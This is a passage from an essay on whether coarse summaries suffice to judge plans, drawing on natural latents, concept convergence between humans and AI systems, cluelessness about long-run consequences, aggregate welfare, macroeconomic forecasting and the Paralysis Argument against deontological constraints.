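If someone rolls a die of unknown bias many times, the bias is a mediator. Early rolls help predict later ones only by giving evidence about the bias.

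A variable $\Lambda'$ has the redundancy property if either part alone determines it, so that $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which a viewer can tell from any small patch of its frame. A natural latent is a variable with both properties, so it accounts for everything the parts share and can be worked out from any one of them.

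The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is the standard example of a natural latent. Measuring one small region of the gas gives a very precise estimate of the temperature everywhere, which provides redundancy. Because molecular motion is chaotic, the details of two well-separated regions are approximately independent once the temperature is known, which provides mediation. Similarly, when one component of a system's state persists over time while the rest gets scrambled, the persistent component is a natural latent between the early and late states. This may help explain why different observers pick out lasting objects.

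The central theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose $\Lambda$ is a mediator and $\Lambda'$ is redundant, and fix the value of $\Lambda$. The two parts are now independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But both equal $\Lambda'$, so they always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so fixing $\Lambda$ also fixes $\Lambda'$.

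Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for errors and work through an example. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, that is, which side came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, since both batches will almost always favour the same side unless the coin is very close to fair. After seeing only the second batch, one has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

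If Alice's latent variable is natural, it is redundant, so any mediator Bob uses will determine it, which is the guarantee she wants. The converse also holds. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent variable, since it trivially accounts for everything it shares with $X_2$, or he could use $X_2$. So if Alice's variable can be worked out from any mediator Bob picks, it can be worked out from each part alone. Natural latents are therefore the only mediators with this guarantee.

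This is a strong result about translation, but it requires several conditions. Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide the world into parts and on their predictions about those parts, and each must have variables that fully explain what the parts share. Some systems have no natural latent at all. Where one exists, the theorem shows that a translation exists, but Alice and Bob still have to find out which of their words refer to the latent.

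The theorem also doesn't show whether people value natural latents. In the city, the dryness of the year is roughly a natural latent across districts, because any district's records reveal it and it explains much of what their records have in common. Which household had a burst pipe isn't a natural latent across households, because the records of other households don't reveal it, but it may still be one between the plumber's invoice and the resident's memory. Whether a fact is a natural latent therefore depends on which parts one compares. A fact can also be a natural latent without mattering to anybody, such as the temperature of a gas cloud in an uninhabited galaxy.

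### Shared concepts that come apart

People and AI systems do share many concepts in practice. One of two explanations is Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that the world offers a limited set of good summaries and that a wide variety of minds will come to use them. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of that research programme by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, found mixed evidence from neural networks. Researchers can often align the internal representations of different networks, but in one experiment networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, still learned different representations.

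*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, proposes a weaker explanation by analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both need to swim fast, not because they inherited their shape from a common ancestor. But the shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which lack one but hunt in the same water, look nothing like sharks. On this view, minds arrive at the same concepts when they learn from similar surroundings under similar pressures. An apple has about $10^{25}$ microscopic degrees of freedom, but a few numbers, such as its position and momentum, are often enough to predict what it will do. Any mind with limited memory has reason to track those few numbers instead of the microscopic details, so the author expects the concept of a solid object to be very widespread. Other concepts may depend much more on how a mind is built.

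The post's main evidence comes from image classifiers. Classifiers and humans agree about ordinary photographs of apples, but a tiny, carefully chosen change to the pixels can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster with high confidence, while a human still sees an apple. The post cites work by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers on each image at several resolutions at once and required consistent answers. Fooling these classifiers took changes that made sense to people, such as adding green skin and spikes to turn an elephant into a dinosaur. The human-like concept was available in the data, but only classifiers built in a certain way learned it.

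Toasters and apples are both large-scale things, so this problem is different from the one about molecules. Two minds can use only large-scale concepts, give them the same names, and agree on every ordinary case, yet still draw the boundaries differently. A reviewer who reads that the river will stay "healthy" learns a large-scale fact, but perhaps not the one they had in mind. The post's author worries most about the concept of goodness. Some people take the behaviour of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 3 as a sign that training can find a general concept of the good. The author doesn't know whether that concept would survive strong optimisation or fail as the classifier's concept of an apple did. One commenter guessed that "good" as humans understand it is not a natural abstraction, but allowed that it might be.

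A more radical objection is that concepts depend on what the observer wants. *Abstractions are not Natural* illustrates this with an imaginary game on a six-by-six grid of black or white pixels. One player scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. Another scores points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the central square. Neither has enough memory to store a separate instruction for each pixel. The author expects the first player to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second to form "rim" and "centre", although both see the same grid.

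Wentworth replied in the comments that it would count against his hypothesis if capable minds with different aims failed to converge. He expects narrow or weak systems to use only some of the natural concepts, depending partly on their aims. He expects general-purpose systems to need nearly all of them, because otherwise they would have to reason at the lowest level, which could take an exponentially large amount of computation.

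The game is poor evidence about the physical world, because its pixels never affect one another and each round starts from a random grid. The parts therefore share no information, and players have no interesting natural latent to find. The game illustrates values better, because nothing in the grid makes the rim more important than the top half, so that distinction has to come from the player. Similarly, someone who knew every natural latent in a city would still have to ask the residents which ones they cared about and whether they cared about anything else.

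### How much detail people ask for

Experiments with people support part of this. In *Building compressed causal models of the world* (2024), Kinney and Lombrozo propose that people like causal descriptions to be as short as possible without losing information that would change their decisions. They report six studies with 2,364 participants.

One of these had 372 participants. Some imagined choosing which headache medicines a pharmacy should stock, and others made a similar choice about training programmes for new employees. In one form of the medicine task, medicines with an ingredient called Type-1 Reptol helped either 85 or 98 per cent of patients, depending on the participant, and those with Type-2 Reptol helped 70 per cent. Some participants learned that their manager wanted any medicine that helped at least 50 per cent of patients, and others that the threshold was 80 per cent. Both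 types meet the 50 per cent threshold, so the difference between them is useless for that decision, but only Type-1 meets the 80 per cent threshold.

Participants then rated how good it would be to include various statements in a summary for a colleague. Across both tasks, when the threshold was 50 per cent, they rated a general statement, such as one that Reptol reduces the severity of headaches, about as highly as the same statement about Type-1 Reptol. When the threshold was 80 per cent, they clearly preferred the more detailed statement, and more strongly when the gap between the two types was larger. The 408 people who failed the comprehension checks outnumbered those who passed, but the pattern was similar when Kinney and Lombrozo included everyone.

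In *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I’ll tell you what you value* (2024), the same two researchers asked whether people can also infer someone's values from the detail in their description. One of the three scenarios used invented data on how many pupils in different kinds of school passed a mathematics test. Among schools with few recent immigrants, 60 per cent passed in majority-white schools and 45 per cent in the others. One teacher summarised the data by mentioning only immigration, and another mentioned both immigration and race. Participants had to guess which teacher's threshold for an adequate pass rate was 30 per cent rather than 50. If 30 per cent is enough, both kinds of school pass, so race makes no difference. In this scenario, 71 per cent chose the teacher who had left race out. The other two scenarios concerned bicycle ownership and swimming classes, and over all three,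 68 per cent of the 147 participants matched the simpler description with the lower threshold.

These results fit the idea that a summary suits a purpose, and they show how a summary can fail when its writer and reader have different purposes. A summary by someone with a threshold of 50 per cent could be accurate and still omit a fact needed by a reader whose threshold is 80 per cent. The reader may be able to guess the writer's threshold from the amount of detail, but nearly a third of the participants guessed wrong even in these simple cases.

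The experiments don't test whether people value small details for their own sake. The finest distinction was between two types of a drug, and participants wanted that distinction because it helped them follow an instruction. The participants who reasoned backwards from descriptions were all based in the United States. Kinney and Lombrozo also warn that they tested only simple situations that people can grasp in minutes, so the experiments didn't cover anything like a thirty-year water plan.

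### Large-scale values can still be complicated

Human values can be large-scale without being simple. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, argued in the essay *Value is Fragile* that human values have many parts and that losing even one could ruin the future. For example, a mind with every human value except the dislike of boredom might repeat a single excellent experience forever. Boredom concerns the course of a whole life, and people can notice that the same day keeps repeating without examining microscopic details. The example therefore doesn't show that values depend on such details, though it is sometimes read that way.

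*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) lists things people value that seem to have nothing in common, including fast cars, burgers, freedom of speech, Liverpool scoring a goal, the preservation of the tiger and a proof of Fermat's last theorem. A coarse description of the world would capture every item, provided that it had an entry for each.

Human values could also be short enough to write in one line and still depend on details of the world at every size. One commenter on the comprehensibility principle mentioned the Mandelbrot set, a shape that a very short equation defines but that has intricate detail at every magnification. The author replied that the principle doesn't measure simplicity by the length of the shortest definition, and that it covers only the values people have now. People might come to want infinitely detailed things in the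 future.

A reviewer would need a more detailed summary if human values were fine-grained, but needs one that covers more topics if they are large-scale and numerous. Simulating every molecule would not add a topic that nobody had thought to include. The ten-page water summary, for example, covers supply, interruptions, cost and the river, but it would omit a large-scale effect if the plan also closed the public baths where half the neighbourhood meets.

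De Font-Reaulx thinks the list of headings is less of a problem than it seems, because most values derive from others. He is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron, the French president, would not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, though he has never met any such person. He infers it from other things that nearly everyone values, such as health. To make this exact, he writes the value of an outcome $o$ as

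$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i),$$

where $r(o)$ is the value $o$ has in itself and each impact is the difference $o$ makes to the expected value of some other outcome $x_i$. Suppose that Miriam gives having the flu a value of −100 and not having it a value of zero, and that a vaccine would cut her risk from 10 to 4 per cent. Being vaccinated has no value in itself for her, so $r = 0$, but its impact on the flu is worth $-4 - (-10) = 6$.

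This is a good reason to expect that an AI system could predict many values that nobody has told it about, including people's dislike of catastrophes that have never happened. But it doesn't show that there are few basic values. The formula works equally well whether $r$ is nonzero for three outcomes or three thousand, and the system can't derive a basic value it has missed from the others. Derived values also depend on beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI system should help someone smoke if he wants to only because he thinks it is harmless, and leaves the question open.

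The formula also gives a more exact version of the claim that people don't care about molecules. A hairline crack in the dam has no value or disvalue in itself, so its $r$ is zero, but its $V$ may be hugely negative because the crack could lead to a flood in the town below. The plausible claim is therefore that $r$ is zero for microscopic facts, which doesn't justify leaving them out of a forecast.

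Even in this form, the claim doesn't imply that people care only about quantities. Erik and colleagues give families as an example of the high-level structures people care about, and most people care about their own family in particular. A Liverpool supporter isn't consoled by an equally good goal from Everton. Families and goals are large, familiar things that any observer could pick out, but a description that only counted them would omit whose they were, which is what a parent or a supporter most wants to know.

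## Can total welfare be predicted without knowing who is affected?

Parents care which children are theirs, but a reviewer who judges a plan by aggregate welfare ignores such ties. Aggregate welfare is how well off everyone is, added up or averaged, without regard to who has which life. Anyone who uses it accepts a principle that economists and philosophers call anonymity. If two people swap lives, so that each gets exactly the welfare the other would have had, the outcome is equally good. Where $u_i$ is the welfare of person $i$ and $\pi$ is any reordering of the $n$ people,

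$$V(u_1, \dots, u_n) = V(u_{\pi(1)}, \dots, u_{\pi(n)}).$$

Anonymity, the principle that it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare, makes value much coarser. There are 3,628,800 ways to give ten different levels of welfare to ten people, and anonymity treats them all as equally good. A histogram of how many people are at each level is therefore enough to judge the outcome. Someone who simply adds up welfare needs only the total. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst off can also accept anonymity, but needs the histogram.

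Different plans often lead to different people existing, so the anonymity principle needs an extension: replacing someone with another person who is equally well off also leaves the outcome equally good. Anyone who just adds up welfare accepts this too. But anonymity only concerns how good outcomes are. If total welfare depends heavily on who exists, it might still be impossible to forecast without knowing who that will be.

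### How a trip to the shops changes who is born

An identity-affecting action is one that changes which people come to exist. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) explain why such actions are common in *The Paralysis Argument*, a paper mainly about duties not to do harm. Someone who drives to the supermarket for milk slightly slows or speeds up many other people's journeys, and some of those people will conceive a child that day. A typical ejaculation contains about 200 million sperm, and a difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which one fertilises the egg, and so which child is born.

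MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that, if people have one child each on average, an action that affects 700,000 person-days in any way has probably altered a conception. They infer that a single drive to the supermarket has a significant chance of changing who is born. The estimate looks cautious, because one child per person means about one conception per 28,000-day lifetime, so 700,000 person-days would contain about 25 conceptions. They also note that slightly shifting the whole of one person's life will, on average, change the timing of one conception. A thirty-year water plan affects 700,000 person-days almost at once. If the city's 400,000 households contain a million people, one day of roadworks could be enough.

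The new child meets people, delays them and has children, so more and more of the people in later generations are ones who would not otherwise have existed. Some of them will cause car crashes, and others will take the place of people who would have caused crashes. MacAskill and Mogensen expect that, over time, one trip for milk may cause and prevent thousands of fatal accidents, perhaps millions.

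### Lenman's conclusion and Greaves's reply

The philosopher James Lenman used this mechanism in 2000 to attack consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are compared with those of the alternatives. He argued that consequentialists are clueless about what they ought to do because nearly all of an act's consequences are unforeseeable. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout lays out one of his arguments, which starts from the premise that Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust changed the identities of a great many later people. If consequentialism is true, the argument goes, it is therefore almost impossible to tell whether he acted wrongly. Lenman's argument concludes that consequentialism is false, because telling that he acted wrongly is not even close to impossible.

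Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, argues that an act's effects on who is born neither die away nor cancel out. G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart suggested that an act's effects fade like ripples on a pond, but the number of changed identities grows with each generation. Others have suggested that the good and bad effects cancel out, but a sum of many independent steps, each equally likely to be up or down, rarely ends near zero, because its typical size grows with the square root of the number of steps. Suppose that helping an old lady across the road changes which child is later conceived. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if everything that child did in a lifetime differed in value from everything the other child would have done by less than the value of the help. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will in fact have better consequences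 than another.

Her own reply is that people should choose by expected value, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to an extra murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If someone gives the two stories in each pair equal probability, the pair adds nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and not helping. The unforeseeable effects therefore cancel ex ante, judged before anyone knows the outcome, but not ex post, judged by what actually happens.

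Lenman had already objected that this relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give equal probability to possibilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. The rule gives contradictory answers when the possibilities can be divided up in several ways. The probability that the next book from a shelf will be red could be one half, because it is either red or not, or one fifth, because it is red, green, blue, yellow or something else. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted rule is false, but argues that some restricted version must be true, since doctors rely on one whenever they draw conclusions from a medical trial. The two stories about the dictator are also exact mirror images, unlike the possible colours of a book. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, similarly argues that nobody can prove the principle independently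 but that all practical reasoning would collapse without it. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, argues that the principle isn't needed, because saving a child has an expected value of one life saved and ignorance of the distant future gives no reason against it.

The post is right that ignorance alone is not a reason against saving the child, but treating the unknown effects as zero is a judgement about them. That judgement seems safe in the old lady's case because of the symmetry.

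### How far apart the totals end up

Simple arithmetic shows how Lenman and Greaves can both be partly right. Suppose that two plans each lead to $N$ lives, with nobody in common, and that the welfare of each life is an independent draw from the same distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The variances of independent quantities add, so each total has variance $N\sigma^2$ and the difference between the two totals has variance $2N\sigma^2$. The typical gap is therefore

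$$\sigma\sqrt{2N} \text{ in total, or } \sigma\sqrt{2/N} \text{ per person.}$$

For 10 billion lives and $\sigma = 1$, that is about 141,000 units in total but only 0.000014 per person. A unit is the standard deviation of lifetime welfare, roughly the gap between an ordinary life and a noticeably better one. So average welfare is extremely predictable, even though the two plans lead to entirely different people being born.

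We can predict which plan will turn out better only if its foreseeable advantage is large compared with this gap. The table gives the chance that the plan that looks better in advance also produces the higher total welfare.

| Foreseeable advantage | Units in total | Chance of turning out better |
|---|---|---|
| One unit for one person | 1 | 50.0003% |
| 0.01 units for each of a million residents | 10,000 | 52.8% |
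| 0.000014 units for each of 10 billion people | 141,000 | 84% |
| Half a unit for each of a million residents | 500,000 | 99.98% |

So Lenman is right about helping one person, and about a water plan that makes a city's residents very slightly better off. Even an excellent water plan falls below the threshold if one looks far enough ahead. If the two plans led to a million times as many different people over the coming millennia, the typical gap would be a thousand times as large, and the chance in the last row would drop to 50.1 per cent. But an advantage that every future person shares grows in proportion to $N$, while the random gap grows only with $\sqrt{N}$, so the advantage becomes easier to detect as the population grows.

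None of this counts against choosing the plan with the better prospects, even if its chance of turning out better is only 50.0003 per cent. Even a very detailed summary would not improve those odds much unless it tracked every conception.

### What happens when lives share a fate

These figures depend heavily on independence. Suppose instead that any two lives under the same plan have a correlation of $\rho$, because the same wars, laws and inventions affect them, and that the two plans remain independent of each other. The typical gap per person becomes

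$$\sigma\sqrt{2\left(\frac{1-\rho}{N} + \rho\right)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.01$ and 10 billion lives, this is about 0.14 units, ten thousand times the earlier figure. Adding more people barely reduces this figure, because the second term doesn't shrink as $N$ grows. At this population size, even a correlation of $10^{-10}$ would double the variance.

Common causes matter here only if they differ between the plans. An asteroid that would strike under either plan lowers both totals and leaves the gap between them about the same. But if only one plan leads to the birth of a tyrant, everyone the tyrant rules is worse off under that plan. How often a single person or firm can change totals this way is an empirical question about institutions.

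MacAskill and Mogensen give one reason for optimism. They consider chaos theory a "red herring" in this debate because chaotic systems combine disorder at the small scale with order at the large scale. Their example of traffic illustrates this. About 100 people die each day in motor vehicle crashes in the United States, or 36,500 a year. If these deaths were independent, the yearly count would typically vary by about 190, or half a per cent, even if one person's trip for milk had completely changed who was on the road. But a new speed limit could change the count much more because it affects all drivers at once. A chaotic system can also have two attractors, so large-scale order doesn't guarantee a single long-run pattern.

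### Effects that point both ways

Greaves thinks the symmetry fails in many important decisions, and calls the result complex cluelessness. In these decisions, we have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act will tend to be substantially better than those of another, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them.

Her example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population, because they may later have children and because parents tend to have fewer children when fewer die. Even if donors knew that the population would grow, they would still have to work out whether that was good or bad. The principle of indifference doesn't apply, because the arguments about overpopulation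 and underpopulation aren't symmetrical. Outside funding of health services might also weaken citizens' demands on their own governments. In the slides for a talk, Greaves estimates that saving a child costs about $3,000 and directly adds about 60 years of healthy life, and she judges that the indirect effects are almost certainly larger.

In the arithmetic above, this is uncertainty about the foreseeable advantage itself, and averaging over people doesn't reduce it. Knowing who is affected wouldn't help much either, because the donor lacks knowledge of large-scale relations, such as how population growth affects prosperity. Greaves says a government's choice about whether to go to war or to raise taxes for schools has the same structure, and a large water plan could easily have it too. She notes that most people make everyday choices of this kind without much distress. She infers that either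 the donors' discomfort is excessive or something other than this structure explains it.

Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails. An old lady who is helped across the road may tell her grandchildren about it to encourage them to help others. They may then grow up to be more charitable and give to the same charities that Greaves finds hard to assess. If so, helping someone across the road also has systematic effects, some of them complex.

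Even a weak chain like this could matter, because the benefit of helping someone across the road is also small, and a tiny chance of an enormous effect could outweigh it. Yim's example therefore shows that the difference is one of degree, but not that every choice is equally hard. That depends on how large the systematic effects are compared with the foreseeable benefit, which nobody knows for a kindness in the street.

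### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, also finds Greaves's account of simple cases too strict, because helping the old lady does change the probability of some unforeseen events, such as falling in love with her son. He calls a case simple if we have no reason to expect either act's unforeseeable effects to be substantially better than the other's. He then explains the difference by distinguishing sensitive from insensitive causes. A cause is sensitive if small changes in the circumstances would stop it from producing the effect, and insensitive if they would not. Helping the old lady is a sensitive cause of a particular child's birth, since the birth also depends on countless other things happening just as they do. Smoking is an insensitive cause of cancer, since it causes cancer in people with all sorts of histories.

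Insensitive effects recur, so researchers can study them. Friederich cites the charity evaluator GiveWell's analysis of four ways bednets might do harm: by making mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, distorting local markets for nets, treating people unequally and drawing skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. GiveWell concluded that none was likely to outweigh the benefits. Friederich also responds to fears of overpopulation by pointing out that life expectancy and child mortality have improved greatly since writers in 1948 and 1968 predicted disaster. This is good evidence about effects over decades but much weaker evidence about the following centuries, and Friederich himself thinks that attempts to improve the distant future are especially likely to backfire.

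Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, accept that the uncertainty remains and change the rule for choosing. They represent a clueless person's beliefs by a range of probabilities instead of a single one. In an example with invented numbers, a donor can either buy bednets, which give one child 10 units, or grant a wish to another child, who is critically ill, which gives that child one unit. Future generations get −100 units if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 if the donor grants the wish, but anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 if the donor buys nets. Granting the wish therefore has an expected value of 6, while buying nets has an expected value between −60 and 15. The nets have the higher expected value only if the probability is below 0.36, so the comparison has no definite answer.

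Kollin and colleagues propose to "bracket", or set aside, the beneficiaries for whom the donor is clueless. That leaves the two children, and the comparison favors the nets by 10 to 1. But bracketing compares the options for one beneficiary at a time, so it has to match each life under one option with a life under the other. When the options lead to different people, there may be nobody to match. Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time instead of persons. Bracketing was meant to help the reviewer choose without knowing the future, but it requires a more detailed summary than total welfare, because a total doesn't show which part belongs to whom.

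In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum held an essay competition on an argument by Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the paper's four authors. According to PhilEvents' *CFP*, he argues that evidence about long-run consequences is too coarse to justify any verdict about which act does more good. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett 2026) reports that the competition drew 76 entries and that the judges, including DiGiovanni, had not significantly changed their minds.

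Elliott Thornley won first prize for arguing that one can rule out some options even with a range of probabilities. If an option is not the best under any probability in the range, some random mixture of the others usually beats it under all of them. Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed degrees of preference instead of a yes-or-no answer. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of half their widths. In the illustration above, the midpoint for the nets is −22.5, so the wish leads by 28.5, which divided by 37.5 gives 0.76. This result depends on the ends of a range that somebody had to choose.

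*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, the other second-place essay, written under the pseudonym Impartial Partially (2026), defends the version of bracketing that considers each person separately. One judge objected in *Results* that this version's verdicts depend on how one identifies people across the options. If "Twiggy" names whoever would end up in a certain good position under option B, then option A is guaranteed to be worse for Twiggy. Adding up everyone's welfare avoids this problem because the total doesn't depend on who Twiggy is.

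### An economy described by one number

In 1998 Per Krusell and Anthony Smith analysed a model economy in which economists can check how much a forecaster needs to know about the distribution of wealth. It has a vast number of households, which start out alike but have different luck at work. They can't insure themselves against bad luck and can borrow only up to a limit. Changes in productivity affect all of them at once. To decide how much to save, each household has to forecast wages and interest rates, which depend on the total stock of capital. Next year's stock depends on what every household saves, and so in principle on the whole distribution of wealth.

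Krusell and Smith found that average wealth was almost enough. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives their forecasting rule, which in logarithms is

$$\log m' = A(a) + B(a)\log m,$$

where $m$ is average wealth now, $m'$ is the forecast for the next period and $a$ is the state of productivity. The rule has an $R^2$ above 0.9999, meaning that it leaves less than 0.01 per cent of the variance unexplained. Its typical error is therefore less than 1 per cent of the usual swings in average wealth. It works because most households save nearly the same share of an extra dollar, so it hardly matters to the total who gets the dollar. The exceptions are mainly poor households, which own too little of the capital to affect it much.

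Average wealth and productivity thus form an almost closed description of this economy. But this result is partly built into the model, because its households forecast with the same rule. In *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025), the author doubts that real people forecast this way and knows of no evidence that anyone forecasts interest rates from the average wealth of Americans.

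In a more realistic model, knowing only average wealth is also not enough to predict the timing of total consumption. Ahn, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *When Inequality Matters for Macro and Macro Matters for Inequality*, let households hold two kinds of wealth, one easy to spend and one costly to convert into cash. Some households own a good deal but spend all their income because their wealth is tied up. When they learn that their incomes will grow, they can't spend much more until the money arrives. Total consumption therefore rises less at first and more later than it would if everyone could draw on savings.

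Even so, a forecaster doesn't need to follow every household. Ahn and colleagues also devised a method in which a computer finds the limited information about the distribution that a forecast requires, so an economist doesn't have to guess that the average is enough. The resulting description is still coarse, but it includes more than the average.

*Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (2025) reports that the distribution has a "non-trivial impact" even in Krusell and Smith's own model, since the same level of productivity can occur with different levels of total consumption, depending on history. This is consistent with the 1998 result because average wealth also depends on history and may account for most of the difference.

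Even a perfect forecast of national output could be a poor forecast of total welfare, because welfare also depends on how consumption is distributed. Economic models usually assume that an extra dollar is worth less to a household the more it already consumes. In one common version, a household's welfare is the logarithm of its consumption. Two households that consume $90,000 and $10,000 then have the same average consumption as two that consume $50,000 each, but only as much total welfare as two that consume $30,000 each. Ahn and colleagues simulate two changes that affect groups unequally. A fall in the productivity of unskilled workers causes a recession that hurts them most, and a rise in the productivity of capital causes a boom that mainly benefits skilled workers. National output would show the overall loss or gain, but not how unequally people shared it.

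Anonymity still holds in all these examples, because it makes no difference which household has the $10,000. Similarly, a reviewer of the water plan who cares about aggregate welfare needs to know the average supply and how many households would get very little water, but not which households they are.

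## Does avoiding harm to particular people require knowing the details?

Anonymity lets a gain to one person make up for an equal loss to another. Many people reject this when someone inflicts the loss. Killing one patient to give her organs to five others would leave four more people alive, but hardly anyone thinks a surgeon may do it. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even if they would have the best consequences, and call such limits constraints. A constraint protects each person separately, so a reviewer can't tell from a total whether a plan breaks one. The reviewer may seem to need a list of everything the plan will do to everyone it affects, including people not yet born.

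### The Paralysis Argument

MacAskill and Mogensen use the trip for milk in an argument against constraints of this kind. The argument starts from the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing an equal harm. They add a second principle because of a case by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A driver is racing along a narrow path to save five people from the tide, and someone who can't get out of the way is walking on it. Most people think the driver must not run over the walker. The doctrine explains why killing one is worse than letting five die, but driving on would also actively save the five. Deontologists therefore also need a harm-benefit asymmetry, on which the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for giving others benefits of the same size.

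Southan's *Summary* lists four further assumptions. The first is that letting people receive a benefit is as good as giving it to them. This rests on a case in which a person can use the only vial of a drug to save one life or let somebody else use it to save five. It seems clear that the person should let the five be saved. The second assumption is that the unforeseeable effects of an act matter far more in total than the foreseeable ones. The third is that there is no reason to expect those unforeseeable effects to be more good than bad. The fourth is that someone who stays still merely allows the distant future to happen.

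MacAskill and Mogensen then imagine the Dice of Fortuna, a pair of enchanted dice in a sealed box. Whoever shakes the box gets a dollar. A total below the average saves a life, and any other total kills someone. They think a deontologist should refuse to shake the box, because neither the dollar nor the chance of saving a life makes up for the chance of killing. They regard driving to the supermarket as much the same gamble, with groceries in place of the dollar.

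A calculation with invented weights shows why their conclusion is so sweeping. Suppose that a trip can be expected to cause $n$ deaths and prevent $n$ others. Count each prevented death as a gain of 1, each caused death as a loss of $k$, where $k$ is greater than 1, and the groceries as a gain of $b$. The trip then scores

$$b + n - kn = b - (k-1)n.$$

Even if $k$ is only 1.1, a trip that causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 others is wrong unless the groceries are worth as much as 100 lives. Staying at home scores zero, because the deaths and rescues that a person merely allows have equal weight.

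So deontologists should try to do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen compare this with *sallekhana*, the ideal death in Jain ethics, in which a person sits motionless until they starve. They consider this conclusion absurd and treat it as a reason to doubt the two asymmetries. Moving into a sealed bomb shelter would not help, since getting there and stocking it would also disturb other people's lives.

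The argument requires knowing only that a plan will eventually lead to someone's death through some chain of events, which is true of every plan for a city. A full simulation could identify the victims, but every plan would have some. More detail would help a reviewer only if deontologists could explain why some of these deaths count against a plan and others don't.

### Harms that nobody can foresee

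James Lenman, who raised the problem of cluelessness, thinks a conscientious person should ordinarily ignore effects that nobody could foresee. If he is right, a summary can leave them out too. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that no sensible definition of "foreseeable" supports this. If it meant "certain", people could ignore the danger of driving drunk. If it meant "more probable than some fixed threshold", the number of victims would make no difference below that threshold. They imagine someone who is about to press a button that brings a small benefit and has a chance just below the threshold of killing one person, but who then learns that it has the same chance of killing a million. Surely this is a reason to reconsider, so the threshold must depend on how bad the harm would be. But that amounts to weighing harms by their probability, which is already part of the Paralysis Argument.

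Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, replies more directly that people can foresee that somebody will die because of a trip to the shops, even though they can't foresee who. Suppose someone could tip a chemical into a well, knowing only that it will turn poisonous at some point. They have a strong reason not to, even if they have no idea who will drink the water or when. Unruh also considers a permission to impose small risks, such as the risk of an explosion from cooking with gas, since people who had to avoid every risk would lose control of their own bodies and belongings. This permission doesn't solve the problem either, because the distant deaths in the Paralysis Argument are nearly certain.

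Another way to narrow the constraint is to limit it to harms that people intend or use as a means. *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), a blog post, credits this suggestion to David O'Brien. It relies on the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm as harder to justify than harm that people merely foresee. Shoppers don't intend any distant deaths. But the driver on the narrow path doesn't intend the walker's death either, so with this restriction alone, the constraint would no longer support the verdict that led to the harm-benefit asymmetry. The post's author suspects that deontological intuitions mostly follow how vivid the victim is. If so, the only reason the distant victims seem not to count is that nobody can picture them.

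### Long chains and sitting still

Other objections concern what counts as doing harm. One is that many of the distant deaths come about through other people's free choices. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of an arms trader who could sell weapons to a murderous dictator. Making the sale seems wrong, even though a competitor will otherwise make it and the dictator's forces would do the killing. Another objection is that the chain of events from a trip to a distant death is so long that some link might fail a given theory's test for doing harm. They reply with the example of a magician's box that contains millions of unknown mechanisms. If pressing its button leaves a person in the front row dead, whoever pressed it has killed that person.

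These cases show that people aren't automatically excused when the harm they cause comes about through other people's free choices or a long causal chain. But the trader knows what the weapons are for, and the magician announces who will die, so in both cases the agent can connect the act to a particular kind of victim, which a shopper can't do.

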